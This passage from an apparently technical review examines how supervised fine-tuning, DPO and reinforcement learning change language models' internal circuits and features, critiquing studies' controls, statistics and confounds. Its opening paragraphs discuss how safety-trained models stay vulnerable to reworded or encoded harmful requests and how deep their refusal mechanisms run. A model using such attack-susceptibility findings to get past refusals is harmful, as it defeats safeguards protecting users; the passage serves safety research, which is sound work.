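The proposed link between circuits and types of attack has a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues say the SFT versions of Llama and Gemma are vulnerable to reworded requests because refusal is concentrated in attention heads. But they also describe Gemma's SFT circuit as evenly spread, and Gemma is about as vulnerable as Llama. Qwen is more vulnerable to encoded text, but it had that vulnerability before safety training.

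Even when a model's refusal behaviour is shallow, its internal states can still contain information about harm well into a response that it fails to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that open the assistant's turn at later points in harmful responses and applied linear probes to the model's states at those tokens. The probes separated harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the response grew longer. The states at the generated tokens gave a much weaker signal.

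Nguyen and colleagues' patching results can't show how deep refusal is in this sense, because their metric compares a single refusal token with a single compliance token. To connect the two senses, researchers would have to repeat the patching at later positions in a harmful response and see whether the components that start a refusal can also interrupt an answer.

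## Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

The difficulty of separating a loss from its data also complicates the broader claim that reinforcement learning preserves more of the starting model's mechanisms than SFT does. The first evidence was behavioural. A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones (catastrophic forgetting), and this seems to happen less with reinforcement learning.

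Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with the same prompts for SFT and GRPO. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. Training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs. As the models improved at the new task, their benchmark scores hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

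### Why the model's own samples might matter

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training text comes from. The example responses in SFT can be very different from what the model would write, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the model already has some chance of producing.

Suppose a model gives one right answer to a question 40 per cent of the time, another right answer 20 per cent, and a wrong answer 40 per cent. Reinforcement learning that rewards both right answers equally might change these probabilities to 65, 33 and 2 per cent. SFT on examples that always use the second right answer might change them to 1, 97 and 2 per cent. Both models are right 98 per cent of the time, but the KL divergence between the original probabilities and the new ones is 0.90 after reinforcement learning and 2.36 after SFT.

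Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting. A curve based on the divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier, regardless of the training method, and 71 per cent in the language models. For the classifier, they also calculated which correct labels would minimize the divergence. Models trained with SFT on those labels forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. The responses used for training therefore seem to matter more than the loss function.

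*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relation, with a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. But it also finds that SFT causes less forgetting when the training text comes from a GRPO run.

These results concern outputs, and a claim about mechanisms needs evidence from inside the models.

### One dictionary for three models

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. GRPO rewarded correct final answers, while SFT trained the models to imitate full solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Only the problems were the same, although Shi and colleagues call the data identical. The table gives accuracy in per cent on one mathematics benchmark and two benchmarks from other fields.

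| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| after SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| after GRPO | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| after SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| after GRPO | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

To compare the models' features, Shi and colleagues needed more than a crosscoder for each pair. Separately trained crosscoders have different dictionaries, so they can't show whether a feature that appears after SFT also appears after GRPO. The researchers therefore trained one crosscoder on the middle layer of the base, SFT and GRPO models together. Each feature $k$ has one activation and three decoder vectors, and its attribution score for model $m$ is that model's share of their total size:

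$$\text{MAS}_m = \frac{\lVert d_k^{m} \rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\text{SFT}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\text{RL}} \rVert_1}.$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of a vector's absolute values. A feature equally strong in all three models scores 1/3 for each. If the sizes are 0.2 for the base model, 1.6 for SFT and 0.2 for GRPO, the feature's SFT score is 0.8.

Many features had high scores for the SFT model, far more than for the GRPO model. Crosscoders for each pair of models showed the same contrast, as did a repeat with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The GRPO models also did better on MATH500, so they did not keep more of their old features simply by learning less.

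The size of the difference between SFT and GRPO is uncertain for two reasons. First, the crosscoder uses an L1 penalty on decoder length, which Minder and colleagues found can make a shared feature look specific to one model. Larger changes in feature strengths would produce more of these errors, which could exaggerate the difference. Second, half of the crosscoder's training text was reasoning traces by DeepSeek R1. The SFT models had learned to imitate another model's reasoning traces, so this text may have activated their new features more often than those of the GRPO models.

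Shi and colleagues also followed the 50 most model-specific features through five checkpoints of each run. Many of the same features stayed in the top 50 throughout SFT, whereas consecutive GRPO checkpoints shared almost none of their top 50 until late in training. They conclude that the features are set early in SFT, while reinforcement learning keeps reorganizing them. But each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, so the researchers' warning about comparing separate dictionaries applies here. If few features stand out after GRPO, small differences between dictionaries could also change which ones rank in the top 50.

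### Features behind the gains on other tasks

To explain why training on mathematics helped with other subjects, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the base model got wrong and the GRPO model got right. For each of five benchmarks, they looked for features that were more active in the GRPO model at the last token. They kept the features common to all five benchmarks, 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

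Setting these features to zero made the GRPO models fail 14 to 46 per cent of the selected questions. Setting them to a high value made the base models answer 13 to 56 per cent correctly. The features also affected results on two benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find them.

These results depend strongly on the choice of questions. Before the intervention, the base model gets every question wrong and the GRPO model gets every question right, so any disturbance can only raise the base model's score and lower the GRPO model's. If the intervention made the base model guess at random, it would score 25 per cent on questions with four options. On PIQA, one of the two new benchmarks, each question has two options, so guessing would give 50 per cent, while amplifying the features gave 28 and 33 per cent. Some gains are larger than guessing would explain, notably the 56 per cent for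 Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ. To measure the features' specific effect, researchers would need to amplify random features by the same amount and include questions that the base model already answers correctly.

The selected questions may also have more to do with format than with reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base scores 20.1 per cent on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing among five options would give, while the older Qwen2.5-7B scores 77.6. The newer model could probably answer many of the questions in a different format. All seven benchmarks are multiple choice, so features that help on all of them could just help a model answer in that format. Finally, the method leaves out features responsible for anything that GRPO made worse. It also ignores the SFT model, which may have strengthened some of the same features.

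### Heads retained after each method

Rojas Nunez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each method, then repeated the search that had found their 297-head chemistry circuit. They found about 265 attention heads after SFT and 296 after reinforcement learning. The circuit included 52 per cent of the original heads after SFT and 68 per cent after reinforcement learning.

A random set of 265 heads would include 46 per cent of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51 per cent. The SFT result is therefore 6 percentage points above chance, and the reinforcement learning result is 17 points above. Reinforcement learning still keeps more of the original circuit, but about 5 of the 16 points between the methods come from the difference in circuit size.

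Some of the apparent loss may come from the search itself. Another set of figures in the paper gives some idea of how much the results vary. After two passes through the data, retention was 59.0 per cent for SFT and 72.5 per cent for reinforcement learning, up from 69.8 per cent for reinforcement learning after one pass. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that continued training restored part of the circuit, but the 2.7-point increase could also come from the search.

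A larger problem is that, according to the methods section, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to the model they had already trained with SFT. On that description, retention fell to 52 per cent after SFT and then rose to 68 per cent, so reinforcement learning restored heads that SFT had removed from the circuit rather than preserving them. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned, so the original circuit could itself be a product of post-training.

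Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning model kept more of its old abilities even though its outputs had moved further from the starting model's. They measured this divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task, which may explain why their findings seem to contradict each other.

### Stronger and less concentrated connections

Reinforcement learning can keep the same components and still change how strongly they affect one another. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) used edge attribution patching to score the connections between attention blocks and MLPs while models solved mathematics problems. They compared four SFT models with versions trained further by GRPO, DPO or PPO (an older reinforcement learning algorithm),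 using only problems for which both versions gave correct solutions of similar length.

Activation intensity is the average absolute score of all edges. Kurtosis measures concentration and is high when a few edges have far larger scores than the rest. For each model, the table gives the changes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for the longest part of the solutions that the researchers could analyse.

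| Starting SFT model | Further training | Activation intensity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | GRPO | +13% | −38% |
| Mistral 7B | PPO | +20% | −31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | +15% | −27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | −1% | −14% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning activates more pathways and spreads the computation across them, while DPO has weaker or inconsistent effects. Activation intensity fell in some GRPO measurements on very short excerpts, but the pattern was more regular with longer ones.

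The lower concentration, measured by kurtosis, is the more reliable finding. An edge's score includes the gradient of the loss, so if every gradient grew by 20 per cent, intensity would rise by 20 per cent without any edge becoming more important relative to the others, while kurtosis would stay the same. But kurtosis also fell after DPO, so it separates the methods less clearly than intensity does. The researchers tested DPO on only one model and did not apply GRPO or PPO to it. None of the four comparisons includes a model given more SFT instead, so the changes could partly come from additional training of any kind.

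Zhang and colleagues tested whether the changes cause better performance by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's answers are. Intensity rose more at 0.6, where accuracy reached 51.2 per cent, than at 1.0, where accuracy stalled at around 36.5 per cent. This links the internal changes to successful training, but it doesn't show that higher intensity improves accuracy, because a failed run would differ from a successful one in many ways.

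A different measure of diversity moves in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the final states in Tülu 3.1 8B, which is roughly the number of dimensions the model uses. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th main direction, the effective rank is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Four directions with equal shares give a rank of 4. If one direction has a 97 per cent share and the other three have 1 per cent each, the rank is about 1.2. The rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. The findings are compatible because a model can spread its computation over more edges while its final states vary along fewer dimensions. But neither measure shows whether an old circuit survived.

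### Reasoning that the base model already has

Reasoning models provide a harder test, because their long written-out solutions look very different from what their base models write. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to recreate this behaviour in the base models by steering. They studied nine pairs of models in three steps:

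1. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on sentences from the reasoning model's solutions. Its 5 to 15 features served as categories of reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, they trained a steering vector in the base model. They chose text positions where the two models predicted different next tokens and trained the vector to move the base model towards the reasoning model's choice.
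3. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would choose a different token, its activations determine the category, and the matching vector steers the base model.

On average, the hybrid closed about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models for four models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent for four trained by SFT on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The clearest comparison is between three reasoning models that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

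| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on DeepSeek R1's solutions | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

All three reasoning models score between 95 and 99 per cent on these tests, so the size of the gap can't explain the difference. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms it already has, while SFT on another model's reasoning also adds new ones.

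The controls support the first half of this conclusion. In two of the reinforcement learning pairs, the full method closed about 77 per cent of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 per cent, and random vectors made the base model worse. The hybrids steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens, so the base model generated most of each solution without steering. But the reasoning model still determined where and how to steer, so the result shows that the base model can carry out the steps, not that it could organize a solution by itself.

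The second half is less certain, because failing to steer the base model doesn't prove that it lacks the mechanism. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for SFT may reflect the limits of their steering vectors. Recovery was also higher for larger distilled models. The researchers suggest this is because larger base models can already perform more of the teacher's reasoning steps. If so, whether SFT adds a mechanism depends on both the base model and the teacher.

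### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

One behavioural test gives a model many attempts at each problem and measures pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 3 per cent of attempts. Its average pass@16 is 39 per cent and its average pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. If reinforcement learning makes it solve one problem every time and the other never, both averages become 50 per cent, which is higher than before for 16 attempts but lower for 256.

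Li and colleagues tested Tülu 3.1 8B on a set of competition problems after 2,400 steps of RLVR. It beat the DPO checkpoint at pass@16 but lost to it at pass@256. The result fits the view that reinforcement learning makes a model use some of its existing solutions more often and others less. It doesn't rule out a new mechanism, since a model could gain one ability while losing others.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, come closer to showing new components. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with SFT or GRPO and searched for a circuit every 100 steps. SFT added many heads, most of which stayed in the circuit until the end. GRPO added fewer, and these entered and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated. GRPO's final set was small and overlapped little with the heads SFT added.

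A head that enters a circuit may not be new to the task, because its score may only have risen past the cut-off. Park and colleagues also used different text to find the circuits of the reasoning models and the baseline model. For a reasoning model, the clean input was its own way of starting an answer, and the corrupted input was the baseline model's. They reversed the two for the baseline model. Some of the added heads may therefore reflect this difference in text.

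Park and colleagues' tests of the heads' importance gave mixed results. In a distilled 1.5B model, disabling selected new heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics exam, from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one problem. In the 7B version, disabling such heads raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that GRPO training mostly improves the use of existing pathways.

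One reason to expect reuse at first is that GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when all of the model's attempts fail. A new ability would have to develop from rare successes or from practice on easier problems, which could take much longer than the few hundred to few thousand steps in these experiments. A strong test would continue training until the model solved problems that its starting checkpoint could not solve in thousands of attempts, even with steering.

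### What differs besides the method

The internal comparisons vary more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

| Study | Starting checkpoint | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | two base models and one instruction-tuned model | source of the solutions; learning rate |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | an instruction-tuned model | reinforcement learning continues from the SFT model |
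| Zhang and colleagues | four SFT models | amount of training; different models for DPO and reinforcement learning |
| Venhoff and colleagues | base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | recipes from different developers |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and an instruction-tuned Llama model | source of the solutions |

The learning rate alone could explain part of the contrast between features. Shi and colleagues used a rate of 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for GRPO, 50 times lower. In Jain and colleagues' small transformers, the learning rate helped determine whether fine-tuning left an old computation in place. Developers commonly use lower rates for reinforcement learning, so the comparison may be realistic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the method. It would be fairer to train many models and compare them at equal performance on the new task, as Shenfeld and colleagues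 did.

The number of steps is also hard to match, because "step" can mean different things. Shi and colleagues went through the problems once with each method, but GRPO generated eight answers per problem and split each batch into two updates. It therefore made about twice as many updates as SFT, on far more text.

Most of these runs reward only the final answer, but the PPO model in Zhang and colleagues' study received a score for each step of its solution. Rewarding particular steps could change a model's reasoning more directly than rewarding the result. Post-training can also preserve a circuit but change its effect. Gupta and colleagues describe the mechanism for following cues as pretrained, but tuned by post-training.

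The source of the training text is the most important difference to control, since SFT causes less forgetting when the text comes from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues' crosscoder could test whether the same holds for features if its dictionary included another SFT model, trained at several learning rates on correct solutions written by the GRPO model. If this model had as few features of its own as the GRPO model, the original SFT model's training text would be responsible for most of the new features that Shi and colleagues attribute to SFT.

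## When a difference between checkpoints can be credited to training

If SFT and reinforcement learning used the same training text, the text could not explain differences between their checkpoints, but other explanations would remain. One is the random seed, since two runs of the same recipe with different seeds would also produce different checkpoints. Most internal comparisons so far use a single run of each recipe, so they don't show how large the differences from the seed alone would be.

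The statement "DPO changed the heads that carry the user's hint, so the model follows hints more often" contains five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoints differ | The same measurement before and after the stage | The base model already had the property |
| The recipe reliably produces the difference | Several runs with different seeds | Two runs of the recipe differ just as much |
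| The objective is responsible | Runs with the same starting point and data but different objectives | The stage also introduced new data |
| A mechanism changed | Interventions in both checkpoints | Features are active on different texts, but their effects are the same |
| The changed mechanism caused the behaviour | Exchanges of the changed part in both directions | A change elsewhere caused the behaviour |

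*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with the first two claims and also tests the fourth.

### A graph of features that are active together

The study compares checkpoints of Qwen3-1.7B through a co-activation graph. The researchers run 500 texts from the Pile, a public text collection, through each checkpoint and record the residual stream at the last token in layers 14 and 22. Sparse autoencoders trained only on the base model rewrite each state as 50 active features out of 32,768. Each pair of a layer 14 feature $i$ and a layer 22 feature $j$ then gets the weight

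$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} z_i^{(14)}(x)\, z_j^{(22)}(x),$$

where $X$ is the set of texts and $z(x)$ is a feature's activation on text $x$. The sum counts only the 2,000 largest products for each text, and the graph keeps the 10,000 pairs with the largest weights as its edges. An edge means that two features tend to be strongly active on the same texts. Unlike an edge in a circuit, it doesn't show that one feature affects the other.

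The distance between two checkpoints is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap of their edges. If $x$ of the 10,000 edges differ, the distance is

$$D = \frac{2x}{10{,}000 + x},$$

so a distance of 0.06 means that training replaced about 309 edges.

### Comparing with the base model first

The top 1 per cent of active layer 22 features receive 42.9 per cent of the graph's total weight in one GRPO checkpoint and 42.7 per cent in the base model. Shuffling the base graph's weights among its edges lowers this share to about 33 per cent. A researcher who had only the GRPO checkpoint might wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning concentrates the model's computation in a few features.

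Chen and colleagues call this comparison a matched-base control. Only the change from the base model, measured with the same texts and dictionary, counts as an effect of training. Comparing the checkpoint with shuffled weights instead tests whether the concentration is greater than chance.

The dictionary can also produce misleading results. Researchers often count active features to measure whether training made a model's representations sparser. Here the autoencoder fixes that count at 50, so the count can't show a change in sparsity. In an earlier draft, Chen and colleagues also reported that concentration rises with model size, from 51.1 to 84.0 per cent. But the lower figure came from a different model family and counted the top 1 per cent of active features, while the higher one counted 1 per cent of the whole dictionary. With a measure that doesn't depend on dictionary size, concentration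 stayed flat or fell slightly as models grew.

### The rerun band

The rerun band is the spread of distances between runs of the same recipe. For SFT, the researchers trained LoRA models for 29 steps on 900 examples of function calling, in which a model writes a command for a program to execute. They compared one such model and four reruns with the base model. The reruns were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, and the five models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base. Two runs of the same recipe therefore differed by more than half as much as a trained model differed from the base.

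The table gives the results for all recipes. A base distance is outside the band if it exceeds every distance between reruns.

| Model and recipe | Between reruns | From the base model | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
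| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

SFT has a clearly detectable effect in both models. The effect is also clear when all the weights are trained instead of a LoRA, and when random directions replace the autoencoders, so detecting it doesn't depend on the features that the autoencoders learned. DPO's effect is at the edge of its band, and the number of runs outside the band doesn't rise steadily with the number of steps. SFT's effect is larger than GRPO's, but this isn't simply due to updating more of the model, because the GRPO runs trained all the weights while the SFT runs trained only 0.37 per cent as many parameters.

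The DPO counts also show how fragile a result at the edge of the band can be. In the first version of the study, they were 0, 2 and 4 out of 4, which looked like an effect that grew with training. The researchers later found they had built some graphs on different types of GPU. Switching the type of GPU moved an unchanged checkpoint's graph by 0.03 to 0.037, about the distance between two training runs. The researchers suspect that small rounding differences reorder the edges near the cut-off. When they rebuilt the graphs on one type of GPU, the counts became 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew their earlier interpretation.

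### What a number of reruns can certify

The audited SFT model's distance from the base is 17.8 standard deviations above the mean distance between reruns. The six distances between the four reruns are not independent, because each run contributes to three of them, so this gap does not justify the near-zero probability of chance that a normal distribution would give.

Chen and colleagues derive a bound that takes this into account. The null hypothesis is that the base model is no more unusual than another rerun, so swapping the checkpoints' labels would not change any probabilities (exchangeability). In the SFT result, there are five checkpoints, the base and $k = 4$ reruns. All four distances from the base to the reruns exceed all six distances between reruns, so the base is the checkpoint farthest from the others.

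Only one of the five checkpoints can be the odd one out in this sense. Suppose both A and B were, and take a third checkpoint C. For A to be the odd one out, A must be further from C than B is. For B to be the odd one out, B must be further from C than A is. Both can't be true. Under the null hypothesis each checkpoint is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that it is the base is at most 1/5. For $k$ reruns the bound is

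$$p \le \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

The formula doesn't include the size of the effect, so four reruns would still give no better than $p \le 0.2$ if SFT had moved the graph ten times as far. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 reruns, with the base distance outside the band for all of them. The researchers later trained 20 SFT runs, and all 20 were outside the band. They were 0.0571 to 0.0635 from the base and at most 0.0390 from each other, which gives $p \le 1/21$, or about 0.048.

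The null hypothesis is a simplification because it treats the base model as a random member of the group, although every run starts from it. The case for crediting SFT therefore also depends on the size of its effect and on the replication in Llama.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base than any of the four DPO runs. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four separate the four largest distances from the four smallest. If the recipe made no difference, the probability of such a split would be at most 1/35. This shows that the two recipes have different effects, but the objective may not be the cause, because the DPO runs also used different data and a learning rate ten times lower.

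### Why a result inside the band doesn't mean no change

Suppose every run of a recipe makes the same 100 edge replacements in the base graph, and each run also makes another 100 of its own. Each run then differs from the base by 200 edges. Two runs also differ from each other by 200, because each has 100 new edges that the other lacks and keeps 100 old ones that the other lost. The base distance equals the rerun distance, so the test detects nothing, even though all the runs share half of their changes.

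GRPO's distances are consistent with such a shared change, but also with no systematic change, since switching GPUs moves the graph of an unchanged checkpoint about as far. To conclude that there was no meaningful change, the researchers would have to decide in advance how small a change counts as negligible and then show that the actual change is smaller. They didn't run such an equivalence test, and they call the GRPO result a non-detection.

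The GRPO model had learned its task. On 100 held-out function-calling problems, accuracy rose from 53 per cent in the base model to about 89 per cent, while SFT reached 64 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance. The graphs describe the models' states on general text rather than on function calls, so they cannot show that reinforcement learning improves behaviour without much internal change. With graphs built from function-calling prompts, the smallest shift the test could detect was about three times the one SFT produced on general text. The test did not detect SFT on these prompts, so its failure to detect GRPO is only weak evidence that GRPO changed little inside the model.

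The result can also depend on how the internal states are compared. Across five methods of comparison, between zero and three of the four DPO runs at 29 steps fell outside the band. SFT was outside it on all five.

### From a displaced graph to a changed mechanism

Much of SFT's effect on the graph involved one layer 22 feature that responds to numbers, whitespace and markup. Edges leading to this feature carried 63 per cent of the weight of all the edges that SFT dropped but the base and GRPO graphs kept. The layer 14 features at the other end of these edges were active together with the layer 22 feature less often after SFT, but the causal connection had not weakened. Removing them affected the layer 22 feature at least as much in the SFT model as in the base model.

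Chen and colleagues ran a broader causal test on 4,816 new prompts, with graphs of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 edges. They disrupted the layer 14 features that appeared only in the SFT graph. With the largest graph, this changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much on average as disrupting random features that were active equally often. The median effect was 3.5 times as large.

But a feature can matter in the SFT model because it already mattered in the base model. If SFT had given these features a new role, their influence relative to the features found only in the base graph should have been greater in the SFT model than in the base model. With 5,000 and 10,000 edges, their relative influence was smaller. With 2,000 edges, the features from the base graph failed a faithfulness check, so that comparison was inconclusive. The researchers had fixed the test in advance, so they stopped describing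 the result as "rewiring" and claim only that SFT reliably displaces the graph. The test doesn't show that the mechanism stayed the same either, because it covers features in only one layer and one kind of disruption.

The displacement may also be specific to narrow training. All 900 examples teach function calling, and narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's activations on unrelated text. An SFT stage with hundreds of thousands of varied examples might affect the graph differently.

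### What public checkpoints mix together

Public model families usually have only one checkpoint per stage, so they don't show how much reruns of the same stage would differ. In Tülu 3, Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 0.331 from the base model to SFT and 0.204 from SFT to DPO. Two models trained from the DPO checkpoint by reinforcement learning were 0.042 and 0.094 from it, and 0.097 from each other. These two models are the closest to a pair of reruns, but they used different algorithms and recipes. Even two true reruns could not support a result stronger than $p \le 1/3$.

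The band from the small DPO runs can't be used here, because Tülu 3's DPO stage trained all the weights on 271,000 preference pairs. Testing more prompts also doesn't substitute for repeating the training. Gupta and colleagues' many tests of hints make it more certain that the final Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models differ from their DPO checkpoints, but no more certain that another run of the final stage would have the same effect.

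Reruns would still not separate the effect of the training objective from the effects of other changes at the same stage, such as new data. In Chen and colleagues' first set of DPO pairs, every preferred response was a function call, while all 900 rejected responses were long passages of reasoning with no valid call. DPO on these pairs would have taught the model to skip the reasoning, whether or not its function calls were correct. The researchers noticed this before training and rebuilt the set, which left 398 usable pairs. If they had used the original pairs, they might have credited preference training with an effect of the responses' format.

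Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, describe an effect that can look specific to alignment but also occurs in ordinary pretraining. They measured how much of the change in the query and key matrices lies in the 50 directions along which the matrices' inputs vary most. A randomly oriented change would give a value of 1. The average across 14 comparisons of public base and aligned models was 2.08, but a late stretch of ordinary pretraining in Pythia-410M gave 3.30.

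They then trained that model further with three objectives, using the same starting point, optimizer, batch size and number of steps, and three seeds for each objective. The value was 6.91 for continued training on plain text, 3.52 for SFT and 3.74 for DPO. The plain-text figure may be inflated because the researchers used the same collection of text to find the 50 directions. The DPO models also hardly learned their task, improving on only about half of the preference pairs. Still, all three objectives produced the pattern, so finding it in an aligned model doesn't show that alignment caused it.

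Later checkpoints also inherit the effects of earlier stages, so comparing them with the base model can hide what a later stage changed. In OLMo 2 7B, the same measure was 2.67 for the change from SFT to DPO, but the larger SFT update hid this change in comparisons with base, which gave 1.71 for SFT and 1.70 for DPO. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints solves this problem, but a stage's effect can still depend on its starting point. The same DPO training might affect a model without prior SFT differently. For such reasons, Ravulapalli and Chadha describe their comparison of the OLMo 2 stages as observational and don't attribute the changes to individual objectives.

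Updates also differ in size. The final stage of Tülu 3 70B, for example, hardly changed the model's weights. Training for the same number of steps doesn't guarantee updates of similar size. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, DPO's displacement stayed nearly the same from 12 to 60 steps, so a shorter run is unlikely to explain why DPO had a smaller effect than SFT, but its lower learning rate plausibly could.

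Finally, some public checkpoints barely differ from the models they were supposedly trained from. Ruscio and Thompson excluded a DPO version of Llama 3 8B because the matrices they studied had hardly changed from the base model. They also excluded a DPO version of Qwen2.5-7B that was identical to the SFT version to four decimal places. A researcher who missed this could wrongly report that DPO leaves circuits intact. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out Pythia-2.8B because some of its pretraining checkpoints had duplicate weights. Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from the other's before studying the circuits would reveal such cases in minutes.

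### Circuits that move during training

Some researchers find the circuit behind a behaviour and fine-tune only its components, freezing the rest in the hope of leaving the model's other abilities unchanged. This assumes that a circuit found before fine-tuning can be used to predict which components need to change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B in *Navigating by Old Maps*.

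Researchers repeated the circuit search throughout supervised fine-tuning and measured circuit distance, the sum of the changes in each edge's causal effect. Circuits changed even for choosing the right gendered pronoun, a task the model had already mostly mastered. Attention components changed more than MLPs.

The researchers then compared three ways of training Mistral-7B on arithmetic while preserving its ability to answer general science questions. They trained either all components, the 800 components in the original circuit, or 800 random components with the same proportion of attention and MLP components. Training only the circuit worked better than training everything, but not substantially better than training the random components. The benefit apparently came from training fewer components, regardless of which ones they were.

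They also applied the three methods to unlearning, which trains a model to lose an ability. The models were trained to forget either biology facts or induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. In the table, forgetting is the error rate on the task to be forgotten, and retention is accuracy on the science questions.

| Task to forget | Components trained | Forgetting | Retention | Attention distance | MLP distance |
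|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology facts | all | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Biology facts | random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Biology facts | original circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | all | 0.873 | 0.324 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Induction | random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Induction | original circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1.56 | 1.11 |

The original circuit had a small advantage over random components for biology and almost none for induction. *Navigating by Old Maps* attributes the difference to the larger role of MLPs in factual knowledge. MLP circuits change less, so an old circuit remains more useful.

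In a further test on arithmetic, the researchers first trained the whole model and found its new circuit, then restarted from the original weights and trained only the components in that circuit. This gave substantially better results on both tasks, which supports the idea that the circuit after the update is the relevant one. The method isn't yet practical because it requires training the whole model first.

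The study's own results give the strongest reason to think an old circuit can be incomplete and still be useful. Circuits in MLP-heavy tasks drift less, and larger circuits outperformed random components. Some of the measured drift may also be noise from the circuit search. With full training on the biology task, circuits found on different samples of the data had a rank correlation of 0.96 for MLPs but only 0.78 for attention. Noisier estimates would increase the measured distance between attention circuits even if training changed nothing. Running the search twice on the same checkpoint and measuring the distance between the two results would show how much distance the noise adds.

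The most important heads can also stay the same across checkpoints, as in Gupta and Gupta's study of context grounding. A sum over all edges can grow through many small changes while the top heads keep their ranking. But a researcher who examines only the old circuit in the new checkpoint can't tell whether other components have joined it, so they have to search for the circuit in both checkpoints.

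### A design that would support a causal claim

To show convincingly that DPO makes a model follow hints more often by changing particular attention heads, researchers would need to combine controls that existing studies mostly use separately.

1. Start every run from one base model and match the data. One group trains with DPO on pairs of responses, and the other with SFT on the preferred responses from the same pairs. The rejected responses remain an unavoidable difference, since SFT has no use for them.
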